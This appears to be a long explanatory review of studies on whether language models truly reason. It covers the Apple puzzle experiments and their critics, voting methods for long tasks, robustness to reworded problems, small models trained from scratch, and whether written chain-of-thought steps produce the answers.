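| 10 | 1,023 | 5,115 | 8,184 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 20,475 | 32,760 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 40,955 | 65,528 | 81,910 |
| 14 | 16,383 | 81,915 | 131,064 | 163,830 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 163,835 | 262,136 | 327,670 |

An answer doesn't fit in 64,000 tokens at 14 or more disks on the lowest estimate, or at 13 or more on the other two. Any model would fail at those sizes, and Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper. At eight disks, however, the answer needs at most 4% of the token budget. The models had already failed at eight or nine disks, although Khan and colleagues say the reported failures match the limit of about 13.

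Reasoning also counts toward the token budget. The prompt told models to write out the complete list of moves for every solution they considered. At ten tokens a move, six such lists would nearly fill the budget with ten disks, while about 25 would fit with eight disks.

Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut long answers short. In one replication, a model stopped partway through its list, writing that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Such an answer counts as wrong under the test's rules, though it isn't a failure to reason.

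The position of the first wrong move counts against the idea that models generally fail because they stop early. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first error typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, and with ten disks after about 100 of 1,023. Stopping early would not explain an illegal move made before the model stopped.

These positions also show that accuracy on each move got worse as the puzzle grew. The standard solution for eight disks begins by moving the top seven to the spare peg, which is the seven-disk puzzle with two pegs swapped. It then moves the largest disk once and repeats the seven-disk solution to put the others on top:

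127 + 1 + 127 = 255 moves

If a model were equally reliable on every move, its accuracy at eight disks would be about the square of its accuracy at seven. Claude solved a little under 80% of seven-disk puzzles, so it should have solved about 60% of those with eight. It solved almost none, and it usually went wrong within the part it could complete when there were only seven disks. This comparison with a constant chance of error per move, which Khan and colleagues criticize the paper for omitting, makes the collapse look worse.

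Random choice of tokens doesn't explain the failures either. With the temperature at zero, DeepSeek-R1 failed every eight-disk puzzle. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18.2% of them and didn't fail completely until the puzzles had nine disks.

### Impossible puzzles

Lawsen's second objection is correct. Under these rules, a three-person boat can take at most five pairs across the river. The original experiment used that boat for six or more pairs, so models scored zero on puzzles that have no solution.

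The revised paper keeps only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. In their reply to critics, Shojaee and colleagues say that larger groups need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the puzzle. They don't say outright that the puzzles they dropped had no solution, but they point out that most models had already failed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. In a printed trace with only two pairs, Claude rejects legal positions and then accepts a solution that breaks the rules. The mistake therefore affected the results for larger puzzles but not the early collapse in accuracy.

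Lawsen also objects that the Blocks World prompt required the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any solution, although the checking program accepted longer ones too. The prompt printed in the revised paper requires only a sequence of moves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the River Crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and running each one ten times. The model did well with a two-person boat, where the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. It also reliably solved puzzles with a four-person boat and as many as 100 pairs. It had the most trouble with a three-person boat and four or five pairs.

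With a boat for four, any number of pairs can cross by repeating a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back. No actor is separated from their agent, so no rule is broken. For 100 pairs, this takes 98 round trips and a final crossing, or 197 crossings in total. The solution is long, but the solver only has to find that pattern. With five pairs and a boat for three, the pattern can't be used, and the solver must search among many moves that don't lead to a solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain the difficulty partly by comparing this case with larger groups in the same boat, but by their own criterion those puzzles have no solution.

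The number of moves is thus a poor way to compare the difficulty of different puzzles. In Apple's results, models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that need about 100 moves but failed River Crossing puzzles that need 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models saw few large River Crossing puzzles in training. Lawsen points to the puzzles' structure, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes little thought once the solver knows the method.

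### Asking for a few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested the output-limit explanation. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, with each new prompt starting from the position the model had just reached. Accuracy still fell as they added disks, and the model consistently failed from about eight disks. The model also used fewer tokens per request on the puzzles it couldn't solve. It is hard to explain this drop as the model avoiding a long answer, because each request required only a short one.

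In a second version, two copies of the model took turns. They did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth between the same positions.

With ten trials per size and one model, the exact point of failure is uncertain. But shorter answers alone clearly didn't prevent the collapse.

### Letting the model write a program

Lawsen also tried to avoid the long answer another way, by asking for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 had "very high accuracy" and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable percentage. The models clearly knew the algorithm, but they may have only recalled the program, since it is a standard exercise for beginners.

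Khan and colleagues argue that the puzzles reveal an "agentic gap", meaning that the models could solve them but had no way to carry out their plans. In their tests, OpenAI's o4-mini failed on River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat when it could only write text, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles of this kind impossible. With access to Python, it solved the same puzzle by using a program to search the possible moves.

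With Python, o4-mini also solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat. Khan and colleagues treat this as their main result because GPT-4o, an ordinary model that also had Python, ran a faulty strategy and gave an invalid answer, whereas o4-mini replaced its first strategy after a simulation showed that it failed. But the smaller puzzle with a three-person boat is the better test of whether tools remove the collapse. The 20-pair result is weak evidence that they do, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles of this kind with five times as many pairs and no tools.

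Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, gave ordinary and reasoning models two tools, Python and a scratchpad, for all four Apple puzzles. The scratchpad keeps a written record of the current state between calls, so a model can give 1,023 moves in several instalments. With suitable tools, the reasoning models did better than the ordinary ones at every level of difficulty, and they solved River Crossing and Blocks World puzzles that they had failed without tools. Both kinds of model still failed on some problems.

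Tools also helped in *The Deterministic Horizon*, which tests 12 models on a different set of tasks. Accuracy was 17–42% without tools and 76–94% with them. The researchers attribute the failures to the transformer architecture, which they say makes models lose track of exact states after about 19 to 31 steps. That can't be a general limit, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved most seven-disk puzzles, which take at least 127 moves.

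Shojaee and colleagues reply that they banned tools on purpose. Similarly, a teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. Well-known programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so running one would reveal little about whether a model can work through the steps itself.

Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. Someone who needs the puzzle solved should let the model write code, as with Liu and Ran's arithmetic problems. But a correct program doesn't show that a model can follow 255 steps, and many tasks have no standard program to write.

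### People fail at eight disks too

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thought the results confirmed an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise to cases like those in their training data and break down outside them. His main example in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* is the Tower of Hanoi, because first-year students can program it and Herbert Simon solved it with AI in 1957.

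Marcus also acknowledges a weakness in Apple's argument, which is that many people make mistakes with eight disks. He answers that we built computers to be more reliable than people at long, tedious tasks, and that people often fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a machine with gigabytes of it. Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author on the Apple paper, was concerned that the models did no better when given the algorithm. He told Marcus that the argument was never that only models have limits. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus responds to the complaint about output limits by arguing that such a limit is itself a defect.

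These replies support a conclusion about reliability but don't establish that the models fail to reason. If a person who knows the method moves the wrong disk on the 60th move, they have made a slip, and we wouldn't normally conclude that they can't reason. The Apple study included no human participants, so we don't know whether people asked to write down 255 moves would fail in the same places as the models.

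### A million moves without an error

If the models know the method but slip while carrying it out, it should help to give them one move at a time and check each one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), using a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1 mini, a small ordinary model, made every move correctly.

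Each call to the model contains only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model outputs the next move and the resulting position, and an ordinary program passes these on to a fresh call. A well-known strategy of this kind, for an even number of disks, alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it.

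One call per move wouldn't be enough, because even a model that is right 99.9% of the time would make about a thousand mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues therefore repeat each call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single vote is correct with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, then

chance that the correct answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

To solve the whole puzzle, the correct answer has to win at every step. For p = 99.9%, this gives:

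| Lead required (k) | Chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Effectively zero |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only slightly more votes per step.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which wasn't entirely true. Some steps produced the same problem repeatedly, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. To reduce repeated mistakes, the system discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Roughly 10% of answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

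Before the full run, the researchers measured how often single moves went wrong without voting, and found that the error rate hardly changed as they added disks. In Apple's experiment, by contrast, models made mistakes earlier in the solution of a larger puzzle than in a smaller one. The difference suggests that the growing text of a long answer makes each move less reliable, and that having more disks does little harm in itself.

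Gemini 2.5 Pro also received the puzzle in short pieces and still failed at eight disks. The lack of a strategy in the prompts is a likelier reason than the absence of voting. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used Apple's original prompts with minor changes. Those prompts give the rules of the puzzle but no method, so the model had to work out what to do next when it was partway through a solution. Voting can't be the main difference, since a model that is right on 99.9% of moves would solve 77% of eight-disk puzzles without it.

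Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover what they call insight. They supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counts as a step so that they could study execution separately.

### Errors that voting can't correct

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model gets a certain step right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the formula above shows that the right answer wins 23% of the time with a required lead of three votes and under 2% with a required lead of ten, so more voting makes the mistake more likely.

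Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checker Jumping. They gave the models a strategy that, unlike Apple's, identifies a safe move in every position, so the models didn't need to search. Splitting the task into single steps generally worked better than asking for the whole solution. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step with up to 12 disks, which explains why voting works so well there. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern with 15 checkers of each colour.

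Once a wrong position goes into the next prompt, the system cannot detect the error, because each call receives only the current position. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

When the models made a mistake, they had usually chosen the right move and then copied the board incorrectly. They have to write out the new board after each move, and the hard steps involve long rows of identical letters. On some of these steps, o4-mini tended to leave out an R from a row of red checkers, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra B to a row of blue ones. With the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, most mistakes were in choosing the move. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, but they didn't test it.

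They found that a model can often get through a hard step if it starts a little earlier. On GPT-5.2's hardest step with 15 checkers of each colour, it was right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one step before and 100% when it started two steps before. Their method, called LEAD, makes use of this:

1. The model predicts the next step several times, and if all the predictions agree, the system accepts it.
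2. If they disagree, the model writes eight steps ahead, starting from the current position and from the one before it.
3. The system discards any continuation that contradicts the steps it has already accepted.
4. The remaining continuations vote on the disputed step until one answer leads by three.

With single steps and ordinary voting, o4-mini could not reliably solve puzzles with more than 11 checkers of each colour. With LEAD, it succeeded in 76% of attempts with 13 of each colour, which requires 195 moves. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every attempt with up to 16 and in 80% of attempts with 17, which requires 323 moves. Each of o4-mini's attempts with 13 used about 7 million tokens, roughly 15 times as many as one prediction per step would need.

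In the first step of LEAD, the system accepts an error if the model makes the same mistake in every prediction, because the predictions all agree. Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 predictions per step in GPT-5.2's largest puzzle to make this rare enough.

### Planning or execution?

The four puzzles measure more than one ability. Writing out a full Tower of Hanoi solution mainly tests execution if the model knows the standard algorithm. Models could write a program to solve 15 disks but couldn't list the moves for eight, and a small model made over a million moves correctly when given the strategy. Gemini's failure from about eight disks shows that planning still matters, because a model without a clear rule must work out which move comes next.

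River Crossing with a boat for three mainly tests planning, because the solutions are short but it is hard to find one that breaks no rule. With a boat for four, the task becomes repeating one pattern many times, which Gemini 2.5 Pro did well. Checker Jumping requires both planning and execution. A wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable, and even with a rule that avoids such moves, the models make mistakes when copying the board. None of these experiments separates planning from execution in Blocks World.

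Apple's experiments showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 had performance cliffs on all four puzzles, and that built-in reasoning only moved them to harder versions of the puzzles. They don't show that a single limit on reasoning caused all four cliffs. If it did, it would be hard to explain why giving a model a strategy and having it do one step at a time removes the cliff in the Tower of Hanoi up to 20 disks, while the same method runs into trouble with rows of repeated letters in Checker Jumping.

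The newest model in these experiments is GPT-5.2. Pushkin and Abbé ran it at low reasoning effort and gave it the strategy in the prompt. Its results with LEAD show how far it can execute a known plan with a lot of outside help, but not how large a puzzle it could solve from the rules alone.

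## Do the gains carry over to reworded and unfamiliar problems?

Another way to test a high score is to change the problems without making them harder, for example by replacing the names and numbers. If accuracy falls, part of the original score came from familiarity with the original problems. The gains from chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting seem to persist after such small changes, but some reasoning models do very well on one version of a simple problem and very badly on another.

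One source of familiarity is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. The model may then simply recall the answer. Changing the numbers in a question prevents that, but the model may still have learned the type of problem from thousands of similar ones.

A model's CoT score can fall on changed questions even if CoT helps almost as much as before. Suppose CoT raises accuracy from 40% to 85% on the original questions and from 32% to 75% on the changed ones. The CoT score falls by ten points, but the gain only shrinks from 45 points to 43. Kurtulush measured the gain on GSM8K questions with changed names and numbers, and CoT still added 60 to 65 points. Most other studies tested models only with CoT or only without it, so they show how much the score depends on familiarity, but not how much the gain does.

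### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a problem that most adults can solve easily. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? He has the same M sisters plus Alice, so the answer is M + 1. The main test has four versions:

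| Version | Alice has | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

Each model answered every version at least 30 times with each type of prompt. GPT-4 averaged 48% correct with the prompts that let it show its working, but it was almost always wrong on version 3 and almost always right on version 4. With 30 trials, chance would rarely move a success rate by more than about 18 points. Asking models to think step by step tended to raise their averages but didn't remove these large differences between versions.

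To find out whether the models lacked some basic skill, the researchers kept the opening sentence and changed the question. When asked for the total number of girls, which is also M + 1, models did well on all four versions. They could therefore read the numbers, count Alice as a girl and add one. In the original question, they often missed that Alice is one of her brother's sisters.

Versions 3 and 4 also differ in whether the sisters or the brothers come first, which could affect a model's answers. But in another puzzle, about a sister and brother called Alice and Bob, the order never changes, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus still did far better with some numbers than with others.

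For reasoning models, Nezhurina and colleagues used newer puzzles that were less likely to be in the training data. One replaces the siblings with male and female friends who all know each other. These are average scores on six versions of it, in per cent, next to scores on two much harder mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0 | 64.7 | 69.8 |
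| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 79.8 | 58.8 |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 94.5 | 70.0 | 53.7 |
| o1-mini | 90.0 | 63.6 | 52.9 |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-8B | 89.1 | 41.7 | 15.0 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3 | 72.6 | 0.3 |

The last row is hard to explain as a lack of ability, because that model has as many parameters as s1.1-32B and both started from Qwen 2.5. Its near-zero score suggests that it misread the question the same way nearly every time. The wrong answers to the original problem were not random either. On version 3, models mostly answered 4, leaving Alice out, so a majority vote over many attempts would not have helped.

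The results are also evidence that training in reasoning carries over to new problems. Across this puzzle and two harder ones, the largest ordinary models averaged below 20%, while most of the larger reasoning models averaged between 30% and 60%. The developers of s1.1-32B trained it on only about 1,000 worked solutions, none related to these puzzles. The gain is large on average but varies across versions of the same problem.

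The most extreme swing in a reasoning model came from changing one number in a puzzle about two circles of colleagues. When Alice had one female colleague, o3-mini was right more than 90% of the time, but when she had six, it was right less than 10% of the time. Nezhurina and colleagues regard all the versions as equally difficult, but this is debatable. The question is about Matilda, who belongs to both circles. If Alice has only one female colleague, that colleague must be Matilda, so it is easy to see that she is already included in the count. With six, a solver could more easily count her twice.

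The researchers also looked for contamination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, shortly after they had published the original problem. It solved nearly all versions of that problem but did badly on the Alice and Bob puzzle, which they had not yet published. They suspect the original had leaked into its training data, although there were only weeks for that to happen. To show that a leak could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but it still did poorly on the Alice and Bob puzzle.

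The study appeared in January 2026, but the newest commercial model it tested, o3-mini, dates from January 2025, so the results can't show whether current models have the same weakness. The study also used only a few closely related puzzles, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

### Typos, extra spaces and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made 15 kinds of small change to the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. They added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks or irrelevant context, or had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. None of these changes was meant to alter the correct answer.

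They divided the variation in each model's results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between versions of the same question

Suppose a model answers ten questions, each in many versions. It always gets six right and two wrong, and it gets the other two right in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Only its results on the last two questions vary between versions, each with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which averages to 0.05 over all ten questions. Wording therefore accounts for 0.05 / 0.21, or about 24%, of the variance.

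In the real tests, wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than 25% in GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. This doesn't mean that the models lost half their accuracy. These are the average scores on the original questions, in per cent, and the changes in points:

| Model | Original score | Typos and other word changes | Extra symbols or spaces around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
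|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 78.6 | −3.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | −5.5 | 0.0 | −4.0 | −5.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.4 | −3.4 | −3.7 | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | −2.0 | −6.4 | −0.9 | +1.1 |

(These scores are for prompts without worked examples.)

Wording can account for a large share of the variance even when the average drops only slightly, because many answers change from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. Some of these changes are probably due to guessing. A model that doesn't know which of four options is correct may pick a different one after any small change, which is little evidence about questions it can solve. Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on GPQA, where many models guess, and for a smaller share on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. Romanou and colleagues offer another explanation for GPQA and MMLU, that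 models now have similar knowledge of these subjects and so differ mostly in their sensitivity to wording.

Most of these results concern direct prompting. The researchers scored the open-weight models by the probability each model gave each option, and told the commercial models to output only a letter. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

Romanou and colleagues tested CoT in one experiment, with Claude 4.5 Opus and three harmful changes to the questions: typos, extra spaces between words and the deletion of common words like "the". These changes lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without CoT and by 2.38 points with it. They correctly conclude that CoT only weakly reduces sensitivity to wording. The gain from CoT still carried over in full in this model, since it was 0.41 points larger on the altered questions than on the originals.

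### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known experiment of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with 50 different sets of names and numbers. This gave 50 tests of 100 problems each, which they ran on 25 models with CoT. They also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and another with an irrelevant remark. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

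| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also proposed that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

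*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) uses the paper as a case study in statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original, treating the original as exact. By that method, Gemma 2 9B's drop of 7.9 points is about 19 standard errors, which would be overwhelming evidence. But the original score is also uncertain, because it comes from only 100 problems. Ivanova and colleagues recommend a test that allows for this, and it puts the drop at about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

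The critics' argument also applies to the spread of the scores. Gemma's 50 scores have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, which Mirzadeh and colleagues found surprisingly high. If the model had the same 79.1% chance of solving every problem, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.1 points.

In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever the names, so luck should play almost no part. This is a reasonable standard for reliability, and Gemma fails it, because some of its answers changed when only the names did. But the standard doesn't make the drop in the average score more certain, and that drop is the evidence for contamination.

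The new numbers also made the problems slightly harder, with more three-digit answers than in the originals. Gemma's written calculations were correct 98.9% of the time on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. On a problem that takes four calculations, that difference alone would lower accuracy by about two percentage points.

The columns with extra conditions measure how accuracy changes as a problem needs more steps. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs 6 + 25 = $31. Another version lowers the price again after 25 minutes, and the next adds a discount for large bills. The weaker models' accuracy falls steeply as these steps are added, which is not a sign that they had memorised the original problem.

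The irrelevant remarks caused the largest drops. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis. This is an error, but some other remarks are more ambiguous. In another problem, the solver must find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful person might also wonder whether to leave out the donated items. Scores from people on the same problems would show how much of the drop comes from ambiguity.

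People still often cite the paper for the claim that language models can't reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a later post about how 2026 models perform, criticizes this use of the paper. Even in 2024, the strongest models' results hardly fit that claim. Changing names and numbers barely affected the accuracy of GPT-4o and o1-mini, and o1-preview's accuracy stayed above 92% even when problems had two extra conditions. Nezhurina and colleagues, who are critical of claims about reasoning, also conclude that GSM-Symbolic provides no evidence of a breakdown in strong models.

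### Small models trained from scratch

Outsiders can rarely check what data a commercial model was trained on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training their own small transformers on four-letter strings. The models learned two operations. A shift replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and a rotation moves the first letter to the end. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer. For example, a shift turns ACIA into NPVN, and a rotation then turns that into PVNN.

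The models were perfect on the kinds of problem they had trained on. These are the results on new combinations:

| Trained on | Tested on | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair except shift, shift | Shift, shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Every pair except rotation, rotation | Rotation, rotation | 100% | 0.01% |
| Shift, rotation only | Rotation, shift | 0% | 100% |

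In the first row, the model correctly shifted AAAD to NNNQ. A second shift would have restored AAAD, but the model rotated the letters instead and wrote NNQN. In training, a first shift had only ever been followed by a rotation or the end of the problem. In the last row, the model applied the operations in the order it had learned and still got the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result.

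Other changes were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings got none right with three or five letters. Models trained on two operations failed with three and also with one, which is easier, so difficulty can't be the cause. Inserting meaningless tokens into the question also lowered accuracy considerably.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that CoT is a form of pattern matching that fails on problems unlike those in the training data. Some of their tests were bound to produce failures, because a model that has never seen the symbol for an operation can't have learned what it means. The tests with new combinations of known operations are fairer, and the failures there are striking.

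Their theory adds less than the experiments do. Its main result has the form

error on new problems ≤ error on training problems + constant × difference between the two distributions + sampling error

This sets a maximum on the error, so a model could do badly on very different problems, but it doesn't prove that any model must. Under a second theorem, accuracy falls exponentially once problems are unfamiliar enough, but the proof assumes that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a number below one.

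The findings may not apply to the models people use. Zhao and colleagues say that the principles extend to large models, but they didn't test any. Their standard model has four layers and roughly 50,000 parameters outside its vocabulary, while even a small commercial model has billions. The difference in training may matter more than the difference in size. A model trained only on four-letter strings gets no examples of length changing, whereas a large language model has been trained on problems of many lengths and has learned many ways to combine operations.

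Some evidence from larger models points the same way. When Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one puzzle, it learned that puzzle without learning a closely related one. The small models also recovered quickly after fine-tuning on around 70 examples of a new combination, or about 0.015% of the number of possible strings. That speed suggests they already had most of what they needed, but it also means a developer can fix a weakness on a known test without fixing it in general.

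Other results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the claim. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 added up more than 2,000 numbers that it had to look up in an arbitrary dictionary. It can't have seen those particular sums before, but it had certainly seen addition. The result therefore shows that a large model can apply a familiar procedure to new material, but not that it can invent one.

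### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest evidence against pure recall comes from research problems whose answers nobody knew. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

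Another example is 3-SAT, a form of the Boolean satisfiability puzzle in which each condition involves at most three true-or-false variables. Trying every combination of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. Better algorithms had reduced that factor, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it could never fall below some fixed number above one. In October 2026, Anthropic published an algorithm that beats any such factor when n is large enough. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof.

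Contamination can't explain these results. In both cases the accepted conjecture was false, so a model that repeated the accepted view from its training data would have been wrong. The proofs may well combine known techniques, as most human proofs do. But Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, and these goals were novel. Language models can therefore do more than reproduce solutions they have seen.

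These successes are weaker evidence about CoT prompting because they come from systems trained to reason at length, not from an ordinary model told to think step by step. There is also no comparison run in which the same system had to answer directly, so nobody can say how much the written steps contributed.

Mathematical discoveries also don't rule out performance cliffs, because a discovery needs only one correct proof, and people or software can reject the failed attempts. Suppose a system finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 1,000. It has a better than 99% chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts, but its single-attempt accuracy is 0.1%, which would look like zero on an accuracy curve. Someone who needs a correct answer the first time, with no way to check it, would still need to know where that curve falls.

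## Do the written steps produce the answer?

A higher score is better evidence of reasoning if the model's steps are correct and its answer comes from them. In the cafeteria problem, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. These steps are valid because each follows from the question or from an earlier step. To find out whether the answer depends on them, a researcher could change the first result from 3 to 4 and see whether the model answers 10. The steps are needed only if the model can't reach 9 without them. A chain of thought can pass one of these tests and fail another, for example if the model writes valid steps for an answer it had already reached.

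### Worked examples with bad logic

Some early experiments gave models worked examples whose logic was wrong. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the examples from the original CoT experiments by hand. One asks how many chocolates two sisters have left if they start with 32 and 42 and eat 35. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42, adds 35, takes away an unexplained 6 and arrives at the right answer, 39. The researchers then tested a version of GPT-3 on 800 GSM8K problems:

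| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% |
| Steps with their parts in scrambled order | 23.1% |
| Steps with unrelated numbers and wording | 11.0% |

The invalid examples kept 73% of the gain. The experiment changed only the examples that the model read, so it doesn't show that valid logic hardly matters in the steps the model writes. When the model got the right answer, those steps were nearly always valid. The model seems to have already known how to do the arithmetic, and to have learned from the examples to work in order and stick to the question.

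*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) found much the same on the harder tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Newer models may rely even less on the examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that adding noise to the worked examples did little harm to Qwen2.5 models in most settings, probably because these models write steps well without any examples.

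### Training on steps from the wrong problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's own steps have to be right by training small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. One model learned to give only the path. A second learned to write out the steps of a standard search algorithm first, and a third learned to do the same from search steps that belonged to other mazes. On new mazes of the same kind, they found a correct path 10.0%, 79.9% and 83.3% of the time, respectively. The third model's steps were never valid for the maze in question, yet it did slightly better than the model trained on correct steps.

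So relevant content can't explain this gain, and the actual cause is less clear. The extra tokens may give the model more computation when it answers, or the model may learn something useful from the search steps during training, even when they belong to another maze.

A later study, with some of the same researchers, got a different result on word problems. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used computer-generated problems in the style of GSM8K, for which a program can check every step. Their models had 124 million parameters and trained on problems of up to 15 operations. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

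| Steps in the training data | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

(A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.)

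Steps from another problem didn't help here, since the model that wrote no steps did better at every level shown. The 81.7% average also hides a steep decline. That model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven.

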